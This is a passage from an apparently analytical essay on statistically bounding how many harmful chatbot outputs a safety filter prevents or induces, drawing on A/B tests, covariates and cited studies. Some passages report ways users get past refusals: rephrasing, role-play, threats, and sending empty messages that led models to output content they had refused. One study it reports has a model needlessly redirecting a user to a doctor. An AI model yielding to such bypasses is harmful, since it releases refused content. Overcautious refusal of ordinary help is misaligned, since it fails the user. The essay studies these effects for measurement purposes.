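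When both arms show the same rate of harm, the filter could be preventing any share, from none to all, of the harms that would occur without it. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, describe a trial of a drug that temporarily relieves pain, in which 10% of patients die in each arm. The drug might have no effect on anyone's survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. In the first case anyone can take it safely, but in the second, patients who can bear the pain would do well to avoid it. Similarly, a filter with 400 harmful outputs in each arm might be preventing 400 harms and causing 400 others. In that case, fixing the part that causes harm would be worth far more than scrapping the filter as useless, which a company that saw equal counts would probably do.

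When the filter raises the harm rate to 500 per million, the upper bound on θ stays at 400, so even a filter that does damage overall might have prevented every harm that would have happened without it. But induced harm must now be at least 100 per million, so monotonicity is false. For a user who received a harmful output with the filter on, the PN is at least 20%, because the filter caused at least 100 of the 500 harms.

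Companies often test more than two settings. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove sharp bounds for any number of treatments and outcomes. Earlier researchers had checked these bounds only numerically, for three or four values. Suppose a company adds a strict setting and finds 400 harmful conversations per million with the filter off, 100 at the standard setting and 40 at the strict one. Moving from standard to strict prevents 60 to 100 harms per million. The number of those that would also have been harmful with no filter could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the company cannot tell whether the strict setting catches harms that the standard one missed or undoes harms that the standard one caused.

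### Adding data from customers who choose their own setting

Some deployments produce data that can narrow these intervals. For example, a company that sells access to its model may let business customers turn the filter off. As in Tian and Pearl's example of a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, data on these choices can add information to an experiment because the choices are not random.

Suppose the company in the running example also records what happens when customers choose whether to use the filter. Per million conversations, they turn the filter off in 200,000, of which 360 are harmful, and keep it on in 800,000, of which 90 are harmful. Perhaps the customers with the riskiest traffic turn the filter off because it interrupts them most. Some who keep it on may serve users in a language that its rewrites handle badly.

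In the experiment, 100 conversations per million were harmful with the filter on for everyone, and 400 per million were harmful with it off for everyone. Customers who keep the filter on account for 90 of the 100, so the other 10 must come from customers who would turn it off. Customers who turn it off account for 360 of the 400, so the other 40 must come from customers who would keep it on.

| Per million conversations | Customers who turn it off | Customers who keep it on | Total |
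|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful with the filter off** | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| **Harmful with the filter on** | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| **Net reduction** | 350 | −50 | 300 |
| **Prevented harm** | 350 to 360 | 0 to 40 | 350 to 400 |

Applying the simple bounds to each group and adding the results raises the lower bound on θ from 300 to 350 per million. It also shows that the filter causes at least 50 harms per million, which the company could not have learned from the experiment.

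Tian and Pearl's formulas do all this in one step. Write hc for the harm rate when customers choose, here 450 per million. P(off, harmful) is the share of all free-choice conversations in which the filter was off and the output harmful, and the other combinations follow the same pattern. Then

θ ≥ max(0, h0 − h1, hc − h1, h0 − hc)

θ ≤ min(h0, 1 − h1, P(off, harmful) + P(on, harmless), h0 − h1 + P(off, harmless) + P(on, harmful)).

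In the lower bound, hc − h1 is the net reduction among customers who turn the filter off, and h0 − hc is the net reduction among those who keep it on. The two add up to the overall net reduction, h0 − h1, so either can exceed it only if the other is negative. This happens when hc lies outside the range between h0 and h1, meaning that letting customers choose leads to more harm than either uniform setting, as in this example, or to less harm than either. Mueller and Pearl give an extreme case of good choices, in which all patients survive when they decide for themselves but 10% die in each arm of the trial. The drug must then affect some patients.

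Random assignment cannot push hc outside that range, because it makes hc a weighted average of h0 and h1, such as 250 per million with an even split. The two extra terms in the upper bound likewise become weighted averages of h0 and 1 − h1, so they cannot fall below the smaller of those two values. Shu and Li point out that data from free choices add information only when the choice depends on how the person would respond. A company that rolls its filter out to a random 5% of traffic and then a random 50% therefore gets more precise estimates, but the bounds themselves don't narrow.

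The upper bound on θ rarely improves for a safety filter, because each of its extra terms includes all the harmless conversations under one of the settings, and these far outnumber the harms. In the example, a term could fall below h0 only if customers picked one of the settings in fewer than 0.05% of conversations.

Data on what people choose for themselves can narrow the bounds more when the outcome is common, as in Mueller and Pearl's example of a drug that affects women and men differently. The trial alone puts the share whom the drug would save between 28% and 49% for both sexes. Among women who choose for themselves, 19% take the drug and recover and 9% decline it and die. Every woman whom the drug would save must be in one of these groups, so the upper bound falls to 28%. Among men who choose for themselves, 70% recover, compared with 49% in the trial's drug arm and 21% in its control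 arm. This raises the lower bound to 49%, the difference between 70% and 21%. The bounds give exact answers here because of the particular numbers in the example. With a different set of choices, Dawid and Senn get a range of 28% to 40%.

For a safety filter, data on choices may be most useful in disputes with customers who turned it off. Tian and Pearl bound the probability that the filter would have prevented a harmful output in one of those conversations:

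max(0, (hc − h1)/P(off, harmful)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − h1 − P(on, harmless))/P(off, harmful))

The lower bound in the example is (450 − 100)/360, or 97%, compared with 75% for a randomly assigned conversation. It is higher because, as the table shows, at most 10 of the 360 harmful conversations would still have been harmful with the filter on.

All of this requires the experiment and the free choices to cover the same population. It also requires *consistency*, meaning that a conversation must turn out the same way under a given setting whether the customer chose that setting or the company imposed it. Consistency could fail if a customer who turns the filter off adds their own safeguards, and those safeguards change when the company switches the filter back on.

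Dawid and Senn question combining data from separate groups of patients, citing an arthritis trial run in two nearly identical parts. Some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen, and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two parts enrolled noticeably different patients, and outcomes differed between the parts even among patients on lumiracoxib. Tian and Pearl offer a partial check. If the free-choice and experimental data are compatible, the free-choice data cannot contain more harmful unfiltered conversations per million than the experiment finds with the filter off for everyone, or more harmful filtered ones than it finds with the filter on for everyone. The example passes, with 360 against 400 for unfiltered conversations and 90 against 100 for filtered ones. If a company's data fail the check by more than sampling error can explain, the company should not combine the two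 datasets.

An online company can avoid much of this difficulty by taking both kinds of data from the same traffic. It could respect customers' settings in most conversations and, with their agreement, override them at random in the rest. The two sets of conversations would then differ only by chance, and the company would know which setting each customer had chosen before the override. Dawid and Senn note that a researcher who can observe that preference within the experiment can use it like any other covariate. The company could therefore measure the net reduction in each group directly, without the combined formulas.

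## Can a filter cause harmful outputs as well as prevent them?

In the running example, the number of prevented harms is uncertain only because the filter might also induce some. A company that could rule out induced harm would know θ exactly. Whether it can depends mostly on what the filter does after flagging something and on how people react.

### If the filter never induces harm

Monotonicity means that Y(1) ≤ Y(0) in every conversation. Since both outcomes are either 0 or 1, this excludes only Y(0) = 0 with Y(1) = 1, which leaves the induced-harm cell of the Science table empty. Tian and Pearl call the assumption "no-prevention" because, under it, the exposure (here, the filter's absence) never prevents the outcome.

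The induced-harm cell contains θ − (h0 − h1). Setting that to zero gives

θ = h0 − h1

θ/h0 = 1 − h1/h0

In the example, the filter then prevents exactly 300 harms per million conversations, and its preventable share is 75%. The courts' "doubling of the risk" rule would also give the right answer in every case.

Random assignment does not guarantee monotonicity, because it does not affect what the filter does within a conversation. Zhang and colleagues consider monotonicity a strong assumption even in randomised experiments.

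*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* discusses a weaker assumption, stochastic monotonicity, which here means that the filter never raises the *risk* of harm in any conversation. For a model that chooses its words partly at random, this assumption is not enough to determine θ. In the earlier case where every conversation has the same risk and the random draws under the two settings are independent, the filter cuts that risk by three-quarters, yet θ is almost 400 per million, not 300. To get a single number, the company needs a filter that does not change the random draw.

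### When a block can only remove harm

A hard block on a finished response cannot cause a harmful output. The model writes its response, and the filter either shows it unchanged or replaces it with a fixed notice. With the filter off, the user would have received the same response the model wrote, so any harmful output that reaches the user with the filter on would have reached them anyway. Monotonicity therefore holds by construction, and no experiment is needed to support it.

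The blocking arrangements that Hu and colleagues tested could not cause harmful outputs, because they could only remove text and each test conversation had only one turn. For the arrangement that blocked both inputs and responses, the harm rates alone put the share of harmful outputs that blocking would prevent between 74% and 100%. Since blocking could not cause any, the share was 74%.

Products often violate one of the conditions behind this argument. Some filters check a response as the model writes it and stop it partway. Although these filters only remove text, what remains can be worse than the full response, as when an answer about drug doses loses the warning at its end. A longer conversation also continues after a block, and the user may then write something they would not have written otherwise. In that case, the argument holds for the blocked response but not for the conversation,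 which is the unit in the running example.

### Rewrites, second drafts and substitute models

A filter that rewrites a response may leave out something the original included. Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 rewritten replies and found that some that touched on self-harm omitted a hotline or other crisis information that had been in the original. Heavy shortening may help explain these omissions. When the system turned a response into a refusal, the average length fell from 326 words to 61. The researchers could not estimate how common the omissions were because they had no record of how many original responses contained crisis information.

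This is direct evidence that a rewrite can remove something protective, but weaker evidence of induced harm as defined here. The study's labels rate only the severity of sexual, hateful, violent or self-harm content, so they don't count a missing phone number as harm. By those labels, all 117 rewrites that reached users in the main comparison were safe. This is reassuring because the filter had many opportunities to induce harm. Human annotators considered only 16 of the 120 flagged responses harmful, so at least 101 of the rewrites replaced harmless responses. A company that counts the loss of crisis information as harm would need to relabel the replies, and might get a different answer.

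Hu and colleagues also tried eleven rewriting designs with automatic graders. Five of the designs produced one or two more harmful responses than blocking did. Rewriting may not have caused even these harms, since the original responses may also have been harmful and the rewrites may only have failed to prevent the harm.

Some systems discard a flagged response and ask the model for another. If the filter flags a harmless response by mistake, the replacement may be harmful and go undetected. A model can respond very differently to the same prompt. In *RAW*, a study of how chatbot users react to refusals, Kireyev (2026) found identical prompts that the same model refused in one conversation and answered in another.

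Rerouting adds the risk that the substitute model is more permissive than the original. Kireyev's data include three versions of GPT-4, released within a year of each other. On the riskiest prompts, the first refused 11%, the second 42% and the third 26%. These data don't measure harm from rerouting itself, and the prompts differed because different people used the versions in different months, but the gaps are wide enough to justify checking that a substitute is safer than the original. The check matters more if the substitute handles the rest of the conversation, as it does by default in Anthropic's system, because it then also answers later requests that the filter would never have flagged.

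### Trying again after a refusal

If the filter blocks a harmful response but the user rephrases the request and gets a harmful answer anyway, the filter has failed to prevent a harm rather than caused one. The filter causes harm this way only if it blocks a harmless response and so provokes the user into a more aggressive request that succeeds. Of the 120 flagged responses, 104 were harmless, which suggests that mistaken blocks are common enough for this to be possible.

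Kireyev provides the most direct evidence of what chatbot users do next. The study uses public logs of conversations with 15 models to compare what users did when a model refused a prompt and when it answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 datasets large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. A language model classified 3,046 of the messages users sent after a refusal. Among those that weren't empty, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% escalated with tactics such as role-play or threats. After the model had complied, 6.5% of messages used such tactics.

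In one dataset, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model respond again, and in a spot check it often produced the content it had just refused. But these were refusals by the models themselves, not by a separate filter, and Kireyev did not measure how many harmless requests ended in harmful answers because of a refusal, which a company would need to know.

Other evidence suggests that retries in the same conversation may succeed less often than a fresh request. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested models on ambiguous cybersecurity requests. The models complied 17.5 percentage points less often when the conversation contained an earlier refusal than when the request came on its own, and 5.75 points more often when it contained an earlier acceptance. A block could make the model more likely to refuse for the rest of the conversation, if the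 block appears in the model's context. A user can avoid this effect by starting a new conversation.

Refusals can also hurt people without leading to any harmful output. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, one participant was talking about how alcohol affects people as they age when the model told them to speak to a doctor. They felt that the model was no longer on their side. If a company counts only harmful outputs, this case would change neither θ nor the amount of induced harm.

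AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, may also try again. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed from a search index the passages that answered certain questions. The search tool then either returned irrelevant passages, as usual, or replied that it had found nothing reliable. The second response raised the average number of searches by an agent called Search-R1 from 2.9 to 4.6 on one set of questions and from 3.5 to 5.2 on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also searched more, as did Qwen3-8B on one of the two sets, but the other agents in the main comparison did not. This is only an analogy for a safety filter, because the tool was reporting a failed search and the outcome was wrong answers. Those became slightly less common for Search-R1 despite the extra searching. For the two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5, they fell from 64.5% to 10.5%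 on average, because these agents mostly accepted the refusal and said they didn't know.

### An experiment that recorded both versions

An older experiment on Twitter comes closer to showing both outcomes for the same piece of text. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, randomly divided about 219,000 users who were about to post an offensive reply. Half saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply first, and the other half posted as usual. Twitter kept both the draft and the final reply, so the researchers could compare the two for each person who saw the prompt.

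People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a random sample of 100 revisions, 37 were less offensive than the draft, 60 were equally offensive and 3 were more offensive. If that sample is typical, the prompt softened about 8% of those replies and worsened fewer than 1%. Users who saw the prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies and were less likely to write offensive drafts later in the six-week experiment.

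So an intervention with a clear net benefit made a few people's behaviour worse, which an average alone would have hidden. Those cases wouldn't count as induced harm on a yes-or-no scale, because a classifier had already judged every draft offensive, and making an offensive reply more offensive doesn't change its category. On that scale, a prompt could induce harm only if it was shown by mistake for an inoffensive draft. When annotators checked a sample of eligible replies before the experiment, they considered only 5% of them inoffensive.

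### Looking for induced harm in the data

The data can refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it. If the filter never causes harm in any conversation, it cannot raise the harm rate in any group of conversations defined by something fixed before the filter acts, such as the user's language. A higher harm rate with the filter than without it in even one such group, beyond what chance explains, therefore refutes both monotonicity and stochastic monotonicity.

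A filter can induce harms even if the test finds no such group. In the running example's second table, the filter prevents 400 harms per million and induces 100. If every language had that same mixture, the harm rate would fall by three-quarters in each of them, and the test would not detect the induced harms. Kallus shows that the data give a lower bound above zero on the share of people a change harms only if some observable group does worse on average. So once a company has switched the filter off for every group that does worse with it, the lower bound on induced harm is zero, even if the filter still induces harms in the remaining groups.

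Data from customers who choose their own setting provide another one-sided test of monotonicity. Tian and Pearl show that under monotonicity, the harm rate when customers choose must lie between h1 and h0, so the earlier example's rate of 450 per million refutes the assumption. They also point out that the test can be reversed when monotonicity is certain, as it is if the filter is a hard block on single responses. A rate of 450 per million would then suggest that the experiment and the customers' own choices covered different traffic.

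Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025), in *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population*, find that a more sophisticated statistical test would do almost no better with the A/B test alone. They start with an experiment on two units, one in each arm. Suppose one conversation is harmful with or without the filter and the other is harmless either way. The experiment will always produce exactly one harmful output. If instead one is a prevented harm and the other an induced harm, the experiment will produce either two harmful outputs or none, depending on which conversation gets the filter. The average number of harmful outputs is the same in both cases but the spread differs, so someone who could rerun the experiment many times on the same conversations could tell the cases apart.

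A company sees each conversation only once, either with the filter or without it, and Chen and colleagues prove that this makes violations of monotonicity very hard to detect. Among tests that wrongly reject monotonicity no more than 5% of the time, the chance of detecting a violation, averaged over the violations close to any given one, never exceeds 12.6%, however large the experiment. With 30 conversations, 15 in each arm, the best possible test has a 31% chance of detecting a mixture of 18 prevented and 12 induced harms, but it never detects a mixture of 17 and 13. Maximum likelihood, a standard way of turning data into a single estimate, is misleading here because in a large experiment its estimate lands near one end of the interval for θ even if the true value is in the middle. A company therefore has reason to distrust any software that reports an exact number of prevented harms from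 two harm rates alone.

### Allowing for a little induced harm

Between assuming that the filter never induces harm and assuming nothing, a company can assume that induced harm is at most some small share ε of all conversations. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) credits this idea, under the name "ε-limited harm", to a 2023 paper by Mueller and Pearl. Since θ equals the net reduction plus induced harm, a filter with a net benefit has

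h0 − h1 ≤ θ ≤ h0 − h1 + ε.

The earlier upper bound still applies, so ε matters only if it is below h1, the harm rate with the filter on. With ε at 20 per million, the filter in the example prevents between 300 and 320 harms per million, or 15,000 to 16,000 in 50 million conversations. The table shows how the results depend on ε. Its last column gives the probability that the filter caused a harmful output that occurred while it was on, which is at most ε/h1.

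| ε per million | Prevented harm per million | Preventable share | Filter caused a given harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 300 | 75% | 0% |
| **20** | 300 to 320 | 75% to 80% | 0% to 20% |
| **50** | 300 to 350 | 75% to 87.5% | 0% to 50% |
| **100 or more** | 300 to 400 | 75% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The assumption matters most when a user complains that the filter caused a harmful output. If ε is 20 per million, a complaint about a randomly assigned conversation, with no other evidence, has at most a 20% chance of being right. The complaint fails the "more probable than not" standard for any ε below 50 per million. The assumption also strengthens the case for launching the filter. With ε at 20 per million, the filter is worth having unless the company considers one induced harm worse than 16 prevented ones. Without the assumption, that threshold is four.

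The figure for ε has to come from outside the A/B test, most naturally from a review of what the filter changed. Suppose again that the filter flags 2,000 conversations per million, rewrites the flagged responses and leaves the rest alone. If at most 1% of rewrites turn a harmless response into a harmful one, induced harm is at most 20 per million. To support that 1% with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to compare about 300 randomly chosen rewrites of harmless responses with their originals and find no harmful rewrites. Finding none in 101 rewrites, as in the study by Hu and colleagues, would support a limit of only about 3%, or 60 per million, and only if the rewrites resembled the company's own traffic.

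Such a review covers only what the filter wrote. If users keep talking after a block or a rewrite, a harmful answer three turns later may also be an induced harm, and the company can't tell from stored drafts how the conversation would have gone without the filter. The company would then need a larger ε, or a filter that acts only when it can no longer affect the rest of the conversation.

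## How does information about each conversation narrow the interval?

A company usually knows more about a conversation than its arm and its outcome, perhaps including the language, the user's first message and the history of the account. Such facts are *covariates* if the filter could not have affected them. They can narrow the interval for θ, the share of prevented harm, without any assumption about how much harm the filter induces. In an earlier example, customers' own choice of setting narrowed the interval in this way.

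### Applying the bounds within groups

Suppose the company sorts its conversations into groups by a covariate X. Write h0(x) and h1(x) for the harm rates in group x with the filter off and on. The coin toss that assigns conversations to arms ignores the covariate, so every group is a small A/B test of its own. The simple bounds therefore hold for θ(x), the share of prevented harm within the group:

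max(0, h0(x) − h1(x)) ≤ θ(x) ≤ min(h0(x), 1 − h1(x))

The overall θ is the average of the θ(x), counting each group in proportion to its traffic. Writing E for that average, we get

E[max(0, h0(X) − h1(X))] ≤ θ ≤ E[min(h0(X), 1 − h1(X))].

*Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (2012) used this method to narrow Tian and Pearl's bounds.

The new interval can never be wider than the simple one. Its lower bound, the average of max(0, h0(x) − h1(x)), is at least zero because no term is negative, and at least h0 − h1 because each term is at least h0(x) − h1(x). So it is at least the larger of the two, which is the simple lower bound. By the same reasoning, the new upper bound is no higher than either h0 or 1 − h1. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, make the argument with Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages, and apply it to outcomes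 on any numerical scale.

Kallus proves that the interval is also sharp. The proof builds a Science table for each group, with the right totals and with prevented harm at its lower bound. Each group's table can be chosen independently, so every group can be at its lower bound at once, and the overall θ then equals the lower end of the interval. The same construction works for the upper end, and mixtures of the two give every value in between. Zhang and colleagues prove the matching result for the probability of necessity. For a filter, their formula amounts to dividing both ends by the overall h0 to get the preventable share.

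Covariates can narrow the interval considerably. In the example from Zhang and colleagues with a relative risk of 5/9, the exposure lowers the overall rate, so the simple lower bound on PN is zero. Bounding the two halves of the population separately raises the lower bound to the 60% found earlier, because the benefit in one half no longer offsets the harm in the other. The upper bound stays at 100%.

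### A group where the filter backfires

In the running example, the simple interval is 300 to 400 prevented harms per million conversations. Suppose the filter's rewrites are poor in one language, which accounts for 100,000 of every million conversations.

| Per million conversations | One language (100,000) | All others (900,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful with the filter off** | 40 | 360 | 400 |
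| **Harmful with the filter on** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Net reduction** | −30 | 330 | 300 |
| **Prevented harm** | 0 to 40 | 330 to 360 | 330 to 400 |
| **Induced harm** | 30 to 70 | 0 to 30 | 30 to 100 |

The overall comparison subtracts the 30 extra harms in the first column from the reduction of 330 in the second. Prevented harm cannot be negative in any group, so the first column contributes at least zero and the lower bound rises from 300 to 330. This narrows the range for the preventable share from 75%–100% to 82.5%–100%.

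If a user of the badly served language blames the filter for a harmful output, the split also raises the lower bound on the probability that the filter caused it, from zero using the overall harm rates to 30/70, or 43%. This bound is still too low to meet the "more probable than not" standard.

The company's obvious response is to switch the filter off for that language. Harmful conversations then fall from 100 to 70 per million, and the filter prevents between 330 and 360, all in other languages. This interval is less than half as wide as the one for prevented harm in the table's last row, because the filter no longer covers the group that caused most of the uncertainty.

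Whether the bounds are sharp depends on what the company is willing to assume. Jonzon, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) show in *Adding covariates to bounds* that averaging valid bounds over groups always gives a valid bound, but that knowing how a covariate works can support a narrower one. In one of their examples, a covariate affects the outcome only through the exposure. The effect of the exposure must then be the same at every level of the covariate, and calculating bounds separately at each level leaves out this constraint.

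Suppose in all the other languages the filter only blocks finished responses in single-turn conversations, so it cannot cause harm there. It then prevents exactly 330 harms in those languages, and the overall interval narrows to between 330 and 370.

### A group where harm is almost certain

Lowering the upper end requires a very different kind of group. Suppose a risk score calculated from the user's first message lets the company identify 200 conversations per million in which someone is using a known method of attack.

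| Per million conversations | Highest risk (200) | All others (999,800) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful with the filter off** | 190 | 210 | 400 |
| **Harmful with the filter on** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Net reduction** | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| **Prevented harm** | 150 to 160 | 150 to 210 | 300 to 370 |
| **Harmful either way** | 30 to 40 | 0 to 60 | 30 to 100 |

Only 160 of the 200 high-risk conversations are harmless with the filter on, so the filter prevented harm in at most 160 of them. At least 30 of the 190 that are harmful without the filter must therefore be harmful with it too. This caps θ at 370 per million and the preventable share at 92.5%.

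With the risk score, the engineers know that at least 30 harmful conversations per million get past the filter, and that those 30 begin with messages they can already recognise. The overall harm rates could not show that the filter missed any.

### Why ordinary covariates may change little

When the filter reduces harm overall and harm is rare, we can rewrite the two ends of the interval as corrections to the simple bounds:

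lower end = (h0 − h1) + E[max(0, h1(X) − h0(X))]

upper end = h0 − E[max(0, h0(X) + h1(X) − 1)]

The lower end of the interval rises only if the filter raises the harm rate in some group, and it rises by the total increase in harm across such groups. The upper end falls only if h0(x) + h1(x) exceeds 1 for some value of x. A covariate can therefore predict harm very well without narrowing the interval.

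In a topic with 100 times the average risk, 4% of conversations are harmful without the filter. If the filter cuts that to 1%, the two rates add up to 5%, far below the 100% they must exceed to lower the upper end. If a filter removes three-quarters of the harm in every group, a group can lower the upper end only if more than 80% of its conversations would be harmful without the filter, which is 2,000 times the average. Topic, country and account age are unlikely to isolate such a group. Even classifiers that read the response itself can fall well short, as they did in tests by Hu and colleagues, where many of their flags were mistaken.

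Most companies have a better chance of narrowing the interval at its lower end, because a filter might unexpectedly backfire for some languages, age groups or products. Once a company has fixed the filter wherever it backfired, separating conversations by those groups no longer raises the lower end.

A clinical trial shows similar limits. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which patients gargled with either licorice or sugar water before doctors inserted a breathing tube. They bounded the share of sore throats in the sugar-water arm that licorice would have prevented, the counterpart of the preventable share. Their covariates were physical status, body mass index, a score for the shape of the airway, and pain before the operation. Staff asked about pain at three times, and the covariates raised the lower bounds from 48% to 50%, from 71% to 73%, and from 54% to 58%. The upper bound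 stayed at 100% each time because sore throats were fairly uncommon. With only 233 patients, sampling error was much larger than these gains.

The upper end can fall much further when the outcome is common. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, studied an HIV trial in which the good outcome was a rise in the patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, after about 20 weeks. They bounded the share of patients who would have had that rise on one drug but not on a combination of two. Without covariates, the interval was 0% to 43.6%. With covariates, one method gave 0.4% to 31.8%, and five others put the upper end between 33% and 36%. The lower end of 0.4% was too close to zero to establish that the combination harmed anyone.

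Kallus found more evidence of harm in a French experiment that compared standard benefits for unemployed people with counselling from public and private providers. Kallus called the covariates "somewhat uninformative", but they still raised the lower bound on the share of people harmed from zero to a positive figure for three of the possible changes, including the change from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Weak covariates can therefore prove that a programme harms some people, although the intervals remained wide, so the share harmed is still uncertain.

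### How many groups are enough

In principle, splitting the traffic more finely never widens the interval. Liang and Wu prove that a few well-chosen groups are enough to reach the sharp bounds. The lower bound takes two groups: conversations whose covariates predict less harm with the filter than without it, and those whose covariates predict more. The upper bound also takes two, divided at h0(x) + h1(x) = 1. Reaching both bounds at once takes at most four groups.

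Merging groups doesn't change the lower bound if the filter's effect has the same direction in each. Suppose the filter reduces harm by 10 cases in one language and by 20 in another. The lower bound is 30 prevented harms whether the company analyses the languages separately or together. Merging lowers the bound only when the filter reduces harm in one language and increases it in the other, because the increase then cancels part of the reduction.

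A company with 500 topics cannot see the true h0(x) and h1(x), so it has to estimate these rates to decide which side of each line a topic falls on. It has to do this with data separate from the results it uses to calculate the bounds, because otherwise chance differences will look like real ones.

### When covariates settle the question

In each group, the width of the interval is the smallest of h0(x), 1 − h0(x), h1(x) and 1 − h1(x). The overall width is the average of these widths, which are never negative, so it is zero only if they are all zero. The data therefore determine θ exactly if and only if, for almost every value of the covariates, the outcome is certain in at least one arm, which can differ from value to value (Kallus's identification theorem).

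For example, suppose that 100 conversations per million open with a trick that always produces a harmful output with the filter on, and that no other filtered conversation is harmful. If 80 of those 100 are also harmful with the filter off, then exactly 80 conversations are harmful either way, 20 are induced harms, and the filter prevents the other 320 of the 400 harms that would occur without it. The company doesn't need to assume monotonicity, because the covariate determines every outcome with the filter on.

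In a simulation by Kallus, an interval of 0% to 50% narrowed to a single value of 25% as the covariates became better predictors. The theorem's standard is hard to meet for chatbots because a language model picks its words partly at random. Even complete knowledge of the prompt and the user may leave a harmful answer likely but not certain. Getting closer to certainty takes information about the answer itself, such as a logged draft that the model wrote before the filter acted.

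### Which covariates are legitimate

The derivation is valid only if each group contains the same kinds of conversation in both arms. Xie and Li express this rule in terms of causal diagrams, where a covariate must not be a descendant of the exposure, meaning that the exposure must not affect it directly or through other variables. The user's first message, the language, the time of day and the type of account all satisfy this rule. Topic labels satisfy it if the company takes them from the first message, but not if it takes them from the whole transcript, because the filter may have changed the topic of the conversation.

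An invented case shows how a forbidden covariate can mislead. The company groups conversations by whether the user rephrased a request. With the filter on, 2,000 conversations per million contain a rephrased request, and 80 of those (4%) are harmful. With the filter off, 500 per million contain one, and 10 of those (2%) are harmful. The harm rate among these conversations could double in this way even if the filter never induced any harm, because the two groups contain different people. With the filter on, it blocks the first harmful answer, and some users reword the request until they get one. With the filter off, those users get the harmful answer at once and have no reason to reword the request.

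In that case the gap between group sizes of 2,000 and 500 clearly reveals the problem, because a legitimate covariate would place about the same share of both arms in each group. Equal shares are weaker evidence that a covariate is legitimate, since the filter could move some conversations into a group and an equal number out of it.

The company has to calculate risk scores in the same way in both arms, using the same classifier version and the same text. If the classifier runs only when the filter is on, the filter-off conversations have no score. The company can solve this with a *shadow deployment*, in which it runs the filter on live traffic and logs the decisions without acting on them. The company should group conversations by the score of the first message, because users write later messages in response to answers that the filter may have altered.

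An account's history can be used up to the moment of assignment. If the company assigns each conversation separately, that includes everything before the conversation began, even earlier exchanges that the filter interrupted, because the new random assignment does not depend on them. If it assigns whole users, only the history from before the experiment can be used.

### What else can narrow the interval

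Partial knowledge of the causal structure can help when the data are incomplete. A company may have harm rates by language in one table and by topic in another, but no table that combines the two. Xie and Li's linear programs can use both tables together. They can also use a *mediator*, a step between the exposure and the outcome, as long as the covariates account for whatever affects both the mediator and the outcome. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) also derives bounds that use a mediator.

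The assumption is hard to defend for the obvious mediator, whether the filter flagged anything, because risky requests lead to both more flags and more harmful answers. The log of flags is still useful, because a conversation the filter never flagged would have gone the same way with the filter off, provided the filter leaves unflagged conversations alone. Suppose that 85 of the 100 harmful conversations in the filter-on arm contain no flag. Those 85 would have been harmful either way, so the filter can have induced at most 15 harms, and θ lies between 300 and 315 per million. Few covariates could narrow the interval that much, and the company needs only its own logs.

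Engineers may also want to know how a filter causes harm. Yan and colleagues separately bound the share of people whom a treatment harms directly and the share whom it harms through a mediator. For a filter, this could distinguish harm caused by bad rewrites from harm that follows when a block provokes the user. In one of their examples, the direct effect harms half the population and the indirect effect harms the other half, yet the treatment as a whole leaves nobody worse off. Separating the two effects requires strong assumptions about the mediator, even in a randomised trial.

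*Tightening Bounds on Probabilities of Causation By Merging Datasets* (2023) narrows the interval by adding outside datasets on the same outcome but a different treatment. The method is meant for researchers who cannot afford to rerun a study with more covariates. An AI company might use an old test of another safeguard on similar traffic.

Several experiments on the same filter can go further and give a single value for θ, as Wu and Mao (2025) show in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*. Their method needs populations with different harm rates, so cutting one A/B test into random halves achieves nothing. It also assumes that two probabilities are the same in every population. One is the miss rate m, the chance that a conversation that is harmful without the filter is still harmful with it. The other is b, the chance that the filter turns a harmless conversation into a harmful one. Each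 experiment then gives an equation:

h1 = m × h0 + b × (1 − h0)

Two experiments are enough to solve for m and b. Suppose the company in the running example tests the filter on a second product and finds 1,000 harmful conversations per million with the filter off and 190 with it on. The second product has 600 more harms than the first without the filter and 90 more with it, so m is about 90/600, or 15%. In the first product, the filter therefore misses 60 of the 400 harms and prevents the other 340. The filter induces the remaining 40 harmful conversations in the filter-on arm.

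The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption. The same four harm rates would arise if the filter induced no harm at all and missed 25% of harmful conversations in the first product and 19% in the second. That difference would be unsurprising, because people misuse different products in different ways. With three or more experiments, the company can check whether the pairs of harm rates lie on a straight line, as the equation requires. Wu and Mao warn that passing this check does not confirm the assumption, but failing it counts against the assumption. The example with one badly served language would fail even with two groups, because both have 400 harmful conversations per million without the filter, but one has 700 with it and the other has 33. No single pair of values for m and b can produce both results.

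## How are the bounds estimated from a finite sample?

The intervals so far are calculated as if the harm rates in the test were the true ones. If the company ran the test again on similar traffic, it might find 385 harmful conversations with the filter off and 108 with it on, and both ends of the interval for θ would change. The company is therefore uncertain about the harm rates as well as about how the outcomes with the filter on and off pair up within conversations.

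### A confidence interval without covariates

The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. When harmful conversations are rare and independent, the standard error of their count is roughly the square root of the count, so it is 20 for the 400 harmful conversations with the filter off and 10 for the 100 with it on. Each arm has one million conversations, so these are also the standard errors of the harm rates per million. The upper end of the interval for θ is h0, with a standard error of 20. The lower end is h0 − h1, which combines the errors of both arms and so has a standard error of √(20² + 10²), or about 22.

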